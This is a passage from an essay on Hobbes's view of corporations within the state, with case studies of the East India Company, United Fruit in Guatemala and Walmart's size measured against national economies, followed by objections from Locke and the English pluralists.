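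By June 1622, Cavendish was governor of the Somers Islands Company. In March 1623, when the king was trying to control the company, it asked Hobbes and its deputy governor, John Ferrar, to look into the case of a shareholder who had let his planter sell tobacco to anyone. Malcolm took this to be secretarial work, drafting answers to colonists' complaints. Bauer thinks it was more important. The company often paid to send out a shareholder's settlers and got its money back by selling their tobacco, so a shareholder who sold it elsewhere could escape his debt. On either account, Hobbes was working for a corporation that was trying to control its members.

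James I had mixed success. In 1620 he pressed the Virginia Company to re-elect its former head, the merchant Thomas Smythe, but gave way when the shareholders resisted. When he learned that the Virginia Company and the Somers Islands Company were meeting together, he told the latter that he disliked it, since they were "two severall bodies" with their own governors and officers. The small group that benefited from the arrangement largely ignored him.

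The king had more success with harsher measures. In May 1623, after a complaint from the earl of Warwick and other investors and planters, the Privy Council put Cavendish, Edwin Sandys and two Ferrar brothers under house arrest. Cavendish was free within a week, but the king forbade the Somers Islands Company to hold elections until further notice. In the summer of 1624 the crown forced the Virginia Company into liquidation. The Somers Islands Company survived, with Smythe as its governor again.

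### What did Hobbes take from it?

In chapter 22, Hobbes mentions that assemblies in London governed Virginia and the Somers Islands but sent a single governor to each. He explains that people like to share in government where they can be present, but would rather trust one man where they cannot, just as the owner of a great estate prefers one steward to an assembly of servants. Historians disagree about how much else in *Leviathan* comes from his time in the companies.

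Bauer reports that Malcolm thought Hobbes hardly used this experience in his philosophy. Patricia Springborg finds this view too cautious. She reads Hobbes's political treatises as books of advice based on practical experience, and thinks he probably built his list of the state's diseases from things he had seen. Andrew Fitzmaurice suggests that Hobbes may have supplied some of the arguments in the company's dispute with the crown. Hein Jessen admits there is no direct causal link, but thinks the quarrels Hobbes witnessed could have strengthened his belief in strict regulation.

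Bauer makes the largest claim, that Hobbes represented Cavendish on committees that handled the companies' most important business, and that what he learned there permeates his work. This depends a good deal on inference, because Bauer has no record of who sat on most of these committees and works out Hobbes's role partly from the dates when clerks recorded his name.

The best evidence for Bauer's view is Hobbes's rule that everyone who puts money into a trading company should be able to attend its assembly. In April 1623, Cavendish had to defend the Virginia Company against the charge that its government was "democraticall and tumultuous". He told the Privy Council that investors would never have risked their fortunes without a vote in managing them. Hobbes gives almost the same reason for his rule. The rule also fits poorly with Hein Jessen's suggestion, because someone alarmed by shareholders'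 quarrels might have been expected to keep most shareholders out of the assembly. Hobbes's wider scheme of charters and limits is much weaker evidence that the companies influenced him. Hein Jessen notes that English associations already needed the crown's permission, so Hobbes could have learned this part from any lawyer.

### A sovereign able to use the rules

All these rules assume that the sovereign knows what his corporations are doing, which was difficult even for a king whose companies met in London. James objected to the joint meetings only after he heard of them. Shareholders could also lack information, since Smythe never returned the Virginia Company's account books after he left office. Hobbes wants charters that anyone can read and accounts that every merchant can inspect, but a merchant profiting from a breach of the charter has no reason to report it. In 1623 the Privy Council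 acted on a complaint from Warwick's party, which opposed Sandys's, and a company whose members all agreed would have been harder to supervise.

The sovereign must also want to enforce the limits. In 1622 and 1623, the crown was negotiating to sell these same two companies the sole right to import tobacco. A king who expects money from a company has a reason to overlook its faults, and so does a sovereign assembly whose members the company has been paying.

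Above all, the sovereign must be stronger than the body he wants to dissolve. The Virginia Company was an easy case because it was £9,000 in debt by 1618 and its directors were within reach of the king's officers. Hobbes's rule about crowds shows how the scheme fails in harder cases, since a crowd becomes unlawful only when it is too large for the officers to control. Charles I had the same problem with Parliament. Under the rules of chapter 22, the deputies he had summoned were a body politic that he could dissolve once he had nothing more to put to them, but in 1642 he went to war with them instead.

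## Has a corporation ever overpowered a state?

The crown could shut down the Virginia Company because the company was in debt and its directors were nearby. Another London corporation, the East India Company, came much closer to what Hobbes feared. It raised an army, conquered a large part of India and governed it for about a century. It overpowered several states abroad but never the one that had chartered it, though it sometimes bought that state's decisions.

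### A charter without an army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600. The *Charter of the East India Company* made a group of London merchants one body "in deed and in name". It also gave them a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and west of the Straits of Magellan, as the general history *East India Company* explains. Anyone else who traded there without a licence could go to prison and lose his ship and cargo, half to the crown and half to the Company. According to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the crown could revoke the charter on two years' notice if the Company seemed harmful to the state. Hobbes later recommended similar limits on what business a corporation could do, and where and when.

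The English East India Company was weak at first. When its first expedition returned in 1603, it had to find £35,000 at once for wages and the king's dues, and plague had closed the market for its spices. Elizabeth had already complained of its "slackness" because she wanted more voyages than it could pay for, according to a history in the online library ibiblio. The Dutch republic was bolder with its own East India company, allowing it to make war and peace, build forts and coin money. But it demanded an oath of fidelity and the right to inspect the company's accounts, according to another history on ibiblio.

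The English company acquired similar powers from later kings. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to fortify its settlements and to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, then the strongest state in India, but it had few soldiers and lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized its goods and besieged it in Bombay, and in 1690 it had to beg his pardon and pay a fine.

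### The conquest of Bengal

The Company's prospects improved as the Mughal Empire broke up into provinces whose governors ruled almost as kings. Its forces also grew, having been no more than a handful of guards until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India, according to the National Army Museum. The other European companies had armies as well equipped as the English one, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*, so the Company was arming against both them and Indian rulers.

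In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (governor) of Bengal, captured Calcutta after the Company refused to stop fortifying it. Robert Clive retook the town with the Company's troops, a squadron of the Royal Navy and part of a royal regiment. He then plotted against the nawab with Mir Jafar, the nawab's commander, and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against an army perhaps fifteen times as large, but most of that army stood aside. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid large sums in return, of which Clive received £234,000.

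The Company had therefore won over part of Bengal's government before it defeated the rest, so it only had to be stronger than the part that would still fight. Seven years later it won a more conventional victory at Buxar, with around 7,000 men against nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for a yearly payment. Clive expected the Company to make about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The nawab remained nominally in charge of criminal justice. The Company could now use Indian taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. It could also buy Bengal's goods with this revenue instead of silver shipped from Britain.

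Hobbes thought that people owe obedience to whoever protects them. The East India Company had a sovereign's revenue and soldiers well before it accepted a sovereign's duties. During the famine of 1769–70, it went on collecting revenue while a third of Bengal's people died, by the estimate of its later governor Warren Hastings. Historians have questioned that figure, but not that the famine was a catastrophe.

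The East India Company's defeat in 1690 suggests that its territorial expansion in India was not inevitable, though the historian Lucy Sutherland, quoted in *Recruitment and Reform in the East India Company Army, 1760-1800* (2014), thought the Company's whole history there made expansion inevitable. The Company later won in Bengal partly because the Mughal Empire had fragmented and powerful men there wanted a different nawab, and it could not have produced either condition by itself.

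### How large was its army?

John Pemble's *Resources and Techniques the Second Maratha War* (2009) describes how, by the beginning of the nineteenth century, the East India Company had reduced the rulers of Bengal and the Carnatic to figureheads, crushed Mysore, and left Oudh and Hyderabad powerless. In 1803–5 the Company defeated the Marathas, its last great rivals in India apart from the Sikhs. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* describes how the Company's three armies grew over these years.

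| Army | Troops in 1763 | Troops in 1805 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 6,680 | 64,000 |
| Madras | 9,000 | 64,000 |
| Bombay | 2,550 | 26,500 |
| Total | 18,230 | 154,500 |

William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that by 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. This ratio seems to overstate the Company's advantage. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and its regular army was about as large as the total in the table by 1805 and had grown to about 250,000 by 1813. Dalrymple's ratio fits peacetime better. The history *Sahib* puts the number of Indians in the Company's army at just under 200,000 in 1837, when the British army had roughly 100,000 men. On the eve of the rebellion of 1857, the Company's Indian forces, including local contingents and military police, exceeded 300,000.

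For much of its later history, the corporation had more soldiers than the state that created it. Hobbes's argument about the over-great town implies that this should have been extremely dangerous for Britain.

### How Parliament took the Company over

The East India Company never overpowered the British state, because it had no means of bringing its army from India to Britain, and almost everything else it needed was there. Its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, its ships depended on the Royal Navy in wartime, and its European officers were British subjects who mostly hoped to retire to Britain.

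The East India Company ran out of money. In 1767 ministers had claimed a share of the Bengal revenues, and the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. Its shareholders, also counting on those revenues, voted themselves larger dividends. But war and administration in India cost more than expected, unsold tea piled up in London, and a credit crisis in 1772 made borrowing difficult. The Company could not pay its customs duties and asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, more than a tenth of a year's public revenue, and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan.

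Parliament attached further conditions, and over the next eighty-five years it took away most of what the Company had.

| Act | What Parliament changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, and required the directors to show ministers their letters on Indian government | Its trade and the daily government of its territories |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct war, diplomacy and revenue | Its trade and most appointments |
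| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other merchants and asserted the crown's sovereignty there | Its monopoly of tea and of trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended its trade | The administration of India, in trust for the crown, and a dividend paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the crown | A legal existence until 1874 |

Parliament did much of this when the Company needed a loan in 1773 and when its charter was about to expire in 1813 and 1833. This supports Hobbes's view that charters should have time limits, because a fixed term obliged the Company to bargain again.

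In 1857 a rebellion began in the Company's Bengal army. The Company needed the crown's troops to help suppress it, and Parliament ended the Company's rule the following year. Hobbes had worried that a body with an army would threaten its sovereign, but this army did more harm to the Company than to the crown.

### Buying decisions in London

A corporation can control a state's decisions from within without overthrowing it. Such capture is harder to recognise than conquest, because the state might have made the same decisions anyway.

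The best early evidence comes from the 1690s, when rival merchants were asking Parliament to open the East India Company's trade to them. According to an account of the proceedings reproduced by Linguistic DNA, the Commons tried to settle the matter, but the Company's "great Opposition" obstructed it. On 25 February 1693 (1692 in the calendar then in use), the Commons asked William III to dissolve the Company on three years' warning, as its charter allowed. He instead gave it a new charter that autumn.

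Meanwhile, the Company had been spending heavily on gifts to men in power. James Mill reports in *The History of British India* (1817) that these gifts had seldom exceeded £1,200 a year before the Revolution of 1688 but came to nearly £90,000 in 1693. The Commons investigated in 1695 and impeached the Duke of Leeds, one of the king's leading ministers, for taking a bribe from the Company, but he never stood trial. The timing and size of the payments make it likely that the Company bought at least some of its protection.

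This protection ended in 1698, when Parliament gave the trade to a new company whose subscribers lent the government £2 million. The old Company had offered a smaller loan, and the two companies later merged. Bribes could win over ministers for a while, but the war with France, which ended in 1697, had left the government in debt, so it had a stronger reason to favour the larger lender. The episode also shows the weakness of Hobbes's rule that a man may pay members of a sovereign assembly to help with his private business, because Hobbes offered no way to tell such a payment from one that buys the assembly's judgement.

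By the later eighteenth century, some MPs had reasons to support the East India Company without being bribed. Perhaps a quarter of those who sat between 1768 and 1774 owned its stock at some point, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats. Yet the same Parliament imposed conditions on the Company in 1773. Owning stock gave MPs an interest in the Company's survival, but not necessarily in leaving its directors alone. Some may have supported regulation because the directors had nearly ruined their investment.

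In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand the East India Company's government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against his bill as an attack on chartered rights. The Commons passed it by 208 votes to 102. George III then let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy, and the Lords rejected it by 95 to 76. The ministry fell, and the Company helped its opponents in the next election. William Pitt, the new prime minister, consulted the Company's directors before he drafted the India Act of 1784.

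The king had his own reasons for getting rid of Fox, and his message probably turned more peers against Fox's India Bill than the Company did. Pitt's Act gave the Company better terms than Fox's bill would have, especially over appointments, but it still gave ministers control over Indian policy. Those better terms are some evidence of capture, though much weaker than the evidence from 1693.

Ministers also wanted things the East India Company could provide: loans, customs duties, a share of Indian revenue and jobs for their supporters. Because the state depended on the Company's money, it would have had good reason to rescue the Company even if nobody had paid for votes.

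### Was the Company itself a government?

The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a form of government from the seventeenth century onwards. He rejects the account used so far for convenience, in which a trading corporation later acquired an empire. Long before Plassey, the Company was governing towns such as Madras and Bombay, where it raised taxes, ran courts and tried to attract settlers. It also drew authority from several sources, including English charters and grants from Indian rulers, and played one against another. On Stern's view, Plassey changed the scale of the Company's government more than its nature.

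Others see the Company as an instrument of the British state. *Charter granted to the East India Company*, a HISTORY.com article, describes it in the eighteenth century as increasingly "an agent of British imperialism". Edmund Burke put a stronger version of this view to the Lords in 1788, at the trial of Warren Hastings. He called the Company a state in the disguise of a merchant, but insisted that Britain had delegated its powers and must answer for how the Company used them.

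The difference between the two views matters for Hobbes's argument, because if the Company was merely Britain's instrument, one state conquered others through a subordinate, as states have always done, but if it was a government in its own right, a corporation overpowered those states. Royal ships and soldiers were in Bengal in 1757, which supports the first view. But no minister in London had ordered Clive to replace the nawab, and none could have supervised him, because letters between London and Calcutta took many months.

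Stern seems right about the period before 1773, when the Company governed with very little direction from ministers. The instrument view becomes more accurate after 1784, since ministers could give orders through the Board of Control. Neither view explains very well what the Company's men in India did. The Act of 1784 condemned schemes of conquest, and the directors often complained about the cost of war. But between 1798 and 1805 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered more than any of his predecessors. Neither the corporation nor the state had much control over a governor who was several months' travel away.

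Hobbes would have asked who authorised these men. Under chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, a governor who exceeds his charter acts for himself alone, so Clive's plot might have been his own act and taking the money his own crime. In 1773 the House of Commons resolved that whatever British subjects acquired by force or treaty belonged to the state, then declined to condemn Clive and recorded that he had done his country great service. Britain would have found it difficult to disown Clive while keeping the territory he had won.

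Under Hobbes's rule about foreign kings, the East India Company's English charter gave it only private authority in Bengal. The nawab would have agreed, but by 1757 he couldn't enforce it.

### United Fruit and Guatemala

In 1954 Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, fell from power after a quarrel with the United Fruit Company, an American banana company that had no army. The company was Guatemala's largest landowner. It also controlled the main railway and dominated the country's Caribbean port, so the government had to deal with it to export almost anything. In the 1930s the dictator Jorge Ubico had exempted it from most taxes.

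In 1952 Árbenz began to redistribute uncultivated land on large estates, compensating owners based on the value they had declared for tax. The government offered United Fruit roughly $627,000, or $3 an acre, for one tract of about 210,000 acres. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million, or about $75 an acre, on the company's behalf. The offer was low because the company had declared a low value for tax, so it had little basis for complaint.

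The US Central Intelligence Agency then organised a small force of exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, which entered Guatemala in June 1954. The exiles were too few to defeat the Guatemalan army, but many of its officers refused to fight for Árbenz because they expected the United States to send its own troops if the exiles lost. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. As at Plassey, the government fell largely because its own army did not fight. However, the company had no military force of its own, and Castillo Armas was backed by that of the United States.

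Historians disagree about how much the company mattered. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer give it a central role. The company hired the publicist Edward Bernays to persuade American newspapers that Guatemala was turning communist. Its connections in Washington included the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA. Both had worked for a law firm that had represented the company. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argues that the US government feared communism and would have acted without the company. He shows that Guatemalan communists were among Árbenz's closest advisers and helped design the land reform.

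Gleijeses's argument is more convincing. Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against United Fruit, which eventually forced it to give up part of its business. A government that the company controlled would have been unlikely to sue it, though a company can have friends in one department and enemies in another. The United States also gave aid to Bolivia, whose revolutionary government had nationalised its largest tin mines in 1952 but persuaded Washington that it was not communist. The comparison is imperfect because those mines belonged mostly to Bolivians.

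The company still mattered. It had spent years describing Árbenz's government as a communist threat, and US officials who already feared communism were likely to listen. But influencing a government's beliefs is a weaker form of capture than controlling its actions. The company's power within Guatemala before 1954 is easier to establish. It held land, transport and tax privileges that a poor state needed back, and when the state tried to recover some of them, the company could appeal to the much stronger United States.

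### Are the largest companies larger than states?

Companies today rarely have armies, so people who worry about their power often point to their size. In 2000, Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh popularised the claim that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. They ranked companies by sales alongside countries by gross domestic product (GDP).

*How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (2002), by Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman, explains the mistake of comparing companies' sales with countries' GDP. GDP counts the value that each producer adds. If a steel company sells wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to a car company, adding up all three companies' sales counts the wire three times. To avoid this, economists subtract what each company bought from other companies from its sales. The remainder is the company's value added, which equals its wages, depreciation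 and profit before tax combined.

The American retailer Walmart is a good example, because most of its revenue goes to its suppliers. According to Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), its revenue was $713.2 billion in the year to January 2026, nearly all of it from net sales of $706.4 billion. That is about the size of Belgium's GDP. But Walmart's gross profit, which is its sales minus the cost of the goods, was only 24.2 per cent of net sales.

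| Walmart, year to January 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 713 |
| Net sales | 706 |
| Gross profit (24.2% of net sales) | 171 |
| Operating income | 30 |

Gross profit is a rough upper limit on Walmart's value added, because the company also buys electricity, advertising and other services. By this measure, Walmart is no larger than Morocco, whose economy is about a quarter the size of Belgium's. The rest of Walmart's sales revenue, $535 billion, paid for the goods it sold. Statisticians have already counted most of that amount in the output of the farms and factories that produced the goods.

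De Grauwe and Camerman made a similar correction for 2000. They calculated value added for five large industrial firms, found that it averaged about 25 per cent of sales, and applied that ratio to other industrial firms, because few companies published enough information to calculate it directly. For service companies they used 35 per cent. They found 37 corporations among the 100 largest economies, and only two, Walmart and Exxon, in the top 50. The economist John Quiggin, in *Factoid watch* (2003), agreed that the method was correct in principle but was surprised that value added was such a small share of sales.

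Their estimates are crude, and the one for Walmart is too high. They applied the service ratio to its sales of about $193 billion, which gave value added of $67.7 billion. If Walmart's gross margin in 2000 was near its present level, the correct figure was below $47 billion, which would put Walmart outside the top 50. They also say that the US economy was 200 times bigger than the largest corporation, but the figures in their own table give a ratio of about 146. Correcting these errors doesn't make the original claim true. A weaker version is true, since 37 corporations in the top 100 is still a lot, but those 37 together produced less than 4 per cent as much as the 37 largest countries.

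The correction also matters less for software companies than for retailers, which buy most of what they sell. A software company buys relatively little, so its value added is much closer to its revenue. This will be relevant to AI companies, though their power over states is a separate question.

Even an accurate measure of size is little help in judging who could overpower whom. De Grauwe and Camerman acknowledge that size and power are only loosely related, but still find little evidence that corporate power had increased. One of their reasons is that only about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 were still on the list in 2000, and they think companies that come and go quickly have less time to build political networks. This is weak evidence, because the East India Company gained control of Bengal's revenues only eight years after the Battle of Plassey, and a company that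 falls in a sales ranking may keep its political connections.

The East India Company would also have ranked low by GDP in 1757, when it was tiny beside the economy of Bengal. It defeated Bengal's divided government because it could concentrate money and trained soldiers against it, and it grew rich afterwards.

It is more useful to ask, as Hobbes did of the over-great town, whether a corporation could raise the men and money for an army. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, more than almost any army, but they agreed to do jobs such as stocking shelves and driving lorries, and they can leave. Most of its value added goes on their wages, so its operating income of $30 billion is a better guide to what its managers could spend on other purposes, and interest, taxes and payments to shareholders have to come out of that. Belgium, by contrast, can tax its whole economy and compel people to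 pay.

### Which of Hobbes's dangers came true?

These cases match Hobbes's three dangers, rival armed force, divided obedience and a drained treasury, to very different degrees.

| Case | Rival armed force | Divided obedience | Drained treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company in Bengal | yes | yes, after 1765 | yes |
| East India Company in Britain | no, its army was in India | no | for a time, around 1773 |
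| United Fruit in Guatemala | only through the United States | no | yes, through tax privileges |
| Walmart today | no | no | size alone cannot show it |

Bengal is the only case that shows all three, and they reinforced one another there because the revenue paid for the army that secured it. The Company had the largest force any corporation has ever assembled, but it could not use that force against the crown in Britain. The Company strained the British treasury, but the treasury recovered, and Parliament used the Company's debts to gain control over the Company. Guatemala's treasury was drained for years before the coup, which suggests that financial strain can weaken a state without military force.

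Hobbes's list does not include capture, in which a subject influences the government by paying its officials. He saw the danger of a subject too strong to punish, and of a sovereign who pays such a subject to behave. In 1693 the East India Company was weaker than the king, but it was paying his ministers. The Commons had asked William III to dissolve the Company, and he had the legal power to do so, but he renewed its charter.

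## What keeps the state itself in check?

Hobbes would control dangerous bodies within the state through a sovereign stronger than all of them, but this leaves people with little protection from the sovereign. John Locke pressed this objection in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke was arguing mainly against Robert Filmer, who derived the power of kings from the power of fathers, but the objection applies at least as well to Hobbes.

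### Locke's lion

Locke agrees with Hobbes that people without a common judge are in a state of nature, because each has to decide for himself when someone has wronged him and what to do about it. They leave that state by setting up a judge to whom they can all appeal. An absolute prince can settle disputes between his subjects, but if he seizes a man's land, the man has no one to appeal to. Locke concludes that the prince and his subjects are still in a state of nature towards each other. The subject is worse off than he would be without a government, because he may no longer judge or defend his own rights, and the prince has an army.

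Locke admits that absolute rulers give their subjects laws and courts, but he attributes this to self-interest, just as an owner stops his animals from hurting each other because he profits from their work. In section 93 he mocks people who guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". In Hobbes's England the polecats and foxes would include the factions, private retinues and corporations of chapter 22, and the lion would be the king. Locke wanted laws to be made by a parliament or some other collective body whose members would have to obey them.

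In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a subject who claims that the sovereign has broken an agreement with him, while others deny it. No judge can settle the dispute, so "it returns therefore to the sword again". Hobbes concluded that a sovereign should never be a party to such an agreement, whereas Locke thought the problem showed that rulers need a judge above them.

### Who would judge the sovereign?

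Hobbes died ten years before Locke's book appeared, but *Leviathan* contains several replies to it, the best known in chapter 29. Suppose a law forbids the king to tax his subjects without their consent. Hobbes argues that putting the law above the king also puts a judge above him, with power to punish him, and that this judge would be the new sovereign. If another law limits the judge, a third person has to enforce that law, "and so continually without end". A limit therefore only moves sovereignty to whoever enforces it. In Sparta, for example, the kings led the army, but Hobbes thinks the magistrates called ephors were sovereign because they could limit the kings.

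This reasoning still applies when a king tries to limit himself. If he grants a liberty that would leave him unable to protect his subjects, Hobbes treats the grant as void unless the king plainly gives up the sovereignty. A subject may sue the king over a debt or land, but only when the king bases his claim on an existing law. If the king takes the land by virtue of his power, the subject has no case.

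The argument assumes that judges must form a chain, which either ends with an unlimited judge or goes on for ever. Three bodies might instead each be able to stop one of the others, so that none of them is supreme. Hobbes knew of this arrangement, which his contemporaries called mixed monarchy, and rejected it for a different reason. He thought that divided powers "mutually destroy each other", and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign's powers. His claim about divided powers is a prediction, so historical evidence can count against it.

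The government Hobbes described in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, with an assembly in charge of taxes, one man in command of the army and a third party whose consent was also needed to make laws, closely resembles the one Americans set up in 1787. Britain had moved in the same direction in 1689, when the Bill of Rights barred the king from raising taxes, or keeping an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent. Britain later had Jacobite risings and a long conflict over Ireland, but king and Parliament never fought each other again. The United States did have a civil war, in which more than 600,000 soldiers died. Hobbes could fairly cite it as evidence against dividing power, since the two sides disagreed about whether the states or the Union had final authority. But the absolute monarchies of France and Russia also ended in revolution and civil war. Sean Fleming, whose theory of state responsibility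 borrows from Hobbes, seems right to say in his interview with Wessels, *Dr Sean Fleming*, that experience has shown divided states to be "a lot more stable than Hobbes thought".

The resignation of Richard Nixon shows how a state can manage without a final judge. The president, the Supreme Court and Congress each depended on people in the other two to do their jobs. In July 1974 the court ordered Nixon to give a prosecutor recordings of his conversations. He commanded the armed forces and the court could not force him to comply, but he handed over the recordings. He resigned about two weeks later, largely because Congress was ready to remove him.

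A follower of Hobbes might answer that the real sovereign in the United States is whoever can amend the constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But that combination seldom acts and has no soldiers of its own, so it could not protect anybody from day to day, and Hobbes thinks subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

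Hobbes also distrusted arguments from practice. Even if everyone in the world built their houses on sand, he says, it would not follow that they ought to. This is a good reply to an untested custom, but a weaker one when some states with divided power have lasted more than two centuries. Their survival shows that dividing power does not doom a state, but it does not guarantee survival either. Germany's Weimar Republic, which had a parliament, a president and courts, lasted only fourteen years.

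### Is bad government better than civil war?

Another of Hobbes's replies does not depend on whether limits are possible. He argues in chapter 18 that even if a sovereign abuses his power, the greatest harm any government can do to the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. He says people fail to see this because their passions are like magnifying glasses that make every small tax look like a great grievance. They lack the telescope of moral and civil science, which would show them the distant miseries the tax is meant to prevent.

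Hobbes adds that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, since a king can be rich and secure only if his people are. Locke's remark about the owner and his animals is a good answer, because an owner needs a healthy herd but can spare any one animal. Hobbes admits as much when he says that a monarch may take everything a subject has to enrich a favourite. He calls this "a great and inevitable inconvenience", but thinks an assembly would be just as likely to do it.

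A sovereign strong enough to be sure of preventing civil war is also strong enough to do more harm than one. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, largely caused by government policy, killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, probably several times as many as the civil war that had brought the Communists to power. Hobbes's view that civil war is worse than anything a government does was more plausible for seventeenth-century kings, who had few officials and could not have taken grain from every village in a large country.

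Hobbes does leave subjects one protection. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* he holds that no covenant can oblige a man not to defend his own body, so a condemned man may fight his executioner and a suspect need not confess without a promise of pardon. But the sovereign keeps the right to kill the condemned man, who is only permitted to fight back and will almost certainly lose. No one may help him, because Hobbes denies that a subject may resist the sovereign to defend someone else, even someone innocent.

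Hobbes gives rebels somewhat more freedom. When a great many people have already taken up arms together and all expect to die for it, they may go on defending one another until the sovereign offers them a pardon. A cruel king who dealt with his subjects one at a time would never face such a group. To resist him, people would need organisations that existed before he acted against them, and Hobbes wrote the rules of chapter 22 to keep such organisations weak.

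### Churches, unions and clubs

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought a free country should want strong associations. He argued in *Democracy in America* (1835–40) that nobles under the old European monarchies could stand up to a king because they had land and followers. In a society of equals, nobody has that strength alone, so people must join together to get it. He compared an association to a powerful citizen whom the government cannot quietly oppress, and who protects everyone's liberty by defending his own rights. Tocqueville regretted the loss of the old nobles because they could resist a ruler, which was much the same reason Hobbes had condemned great men with too many followers.

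Tocqueville did not extend this trust to every rich organisation. He feared that factory owners would become a new aristocracy that was harsh because it owed its workers nothing beyond wages. His argument therefore supports churches, newspapers and political societies much better than it supports trading companies.

The German legal historian Otto von Gierke gave associations a stronger claim against the state. Hobbes thought that a town or company became a person in law only through a charter from the sovereign. Gierke argued that groups such as guilds and towns already existed as units and that the law merely recognised them. He also believed that they had wills of their own, but one can reject that and still agree that the state did not create them.

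F. W. Maitland, a historian of English law, published a translation of part of Gierke's work in 1900. The online 3:16 AM essay *Maitland's State Trust and Corporation* describes Maitland's state as growing up among many other organised bodies, whereas Hobbes's state begins with a crowd of separate individuals. Maitland's best evidence was the English trust. A chapel without a charter could not own a building as a body, but its members could transfer the building to a few trustees, and a court would make the trustees use it for the chapel. When one trustee died, the others could appoint a replacement. The lawyers' Inns of Court, the insurance market at Lloyd's and the London Stock Exchange all held property this way, and had lasted for generations without asking the sovereign to make them legal persons.

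This is a good objection to Hobbes's scheme, because these bodies were lawful and often powerful but had no charter to limit them. But it does not show that they could manage without the state. If a trustee had sold the chapel and kept the money, its members would have needed a judge with the power to make him pay. Hobbes had made the same point about his bridge, which could not have an overseer until some government had settled who owned it.

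John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest, saw how much power the state's courts could have over a church. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another Presbyterian church. A small minority refused, and in 1904 the House of Lords awarded them all the Free Church's property, ruling that the majority had abandoned the principles that donors had meant the property to support. Parliament had to pass an act the next year to divide the property more sensibly. In *Churches in the Modern State* (1913), Figgis argued that the judges had treated a living society as a fixed trust, and so denied it the power to change its principles. He preferred to think of the state as a community of communities.

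Harold Laski applied the same ideas to trade unions. The legal scholar Martin Loughlin describes him as a disciple of Gierke, Maitland and Figgis from his earliest years. In *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty* (1917), Laski treated the state as one of several groups competing for people's loyalty. It had to earn their obedience each time. In July 1915, for example, about 200,000 coal miners in South Wales went on strike, though Britain was at war and the government had declared the strike illegal. Ministers could not imprison them all and still get coal, and within a week they conceded most of what the miners wanted.

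Hobbes would have called this strike a clear case of divided obedience, but it did not dissolve the British state, and most of the miners were not trying to. They wanted better pay from the mine owners and went back to work when they got it.

### Why did the pluralists lose confidence?

Historians call these English writers pluralists. Runciman's *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997) explains that they held the state to be one group among many, and so not sovereign, and thought that groups might have personalities of their own. Its chapter *The return of the state* describes how their ideas dominated English political theory in the 1910s, then abruptly lost influence in 1920.

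Some of the reasons Runciman gives are personal. Maitland and Figgis were dead by then, and neither had founded a school of historians to carry on his work. In 1925 Laski lamented that Maitland had left no disciples. Laski might have been one himself, but he had lost interest years before. In February 1920 he told his friend Holmes that he had begun a new book, *A Grammar of Politics*, and felt "lyrical about it".

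Deaths and changes of interest cannot explain why no one else took up the theory. In another chapter, *Trusts and sovereigns*, Runciman compares two introductions to English translations of Gierke. Maitland's, from 1900, broadly approves of the idea that associations are real persons. Ernest Barker, who had been Laski's tutor, rejects it in his introduction of 1933, which Runciman takes to mark the end of the movement. Barker feared that the theory would help the state most. If a church or a union is a real person with a real will, then so is the nation, and the nation is by far the largest. He warned that Gierke's theory could turn Hobbes's Leviathan from an automaton into a living creature, with a will that might override all the others.

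Hitler came to power in the same year. Barker seems to have been right to worry, but his argument counts only against the claim that groups have real wills. Maitland's chapels and clubs could protect people from the state whether or not those groups had wills. The pluralists might have seen this more easily if they had read Hobbes differently. They thought of him as a theorist of sovereignty, like Jean Bodin or John Austin, and overlooked his explanation of how a group can be a person without having a life of its own.

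The pluralists also had trouble with disputes between groups, or between a group and one of its members. If a union expels a man and he can no longer find work in his trade, someone has to decide whether it treated him fairly. Hobbes would have sent him to the sovereign's judges. The pluralists had no better suggestion, and giving the state's courts the last word in such cases returns to the state much of the power Laski wanted to take from it. In the 1930s Laski, by then a Marxist, wrote that pluralism had also failed to see how far the state served the class that owned most of the property.

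### Carl Schmitt and the indirect powers

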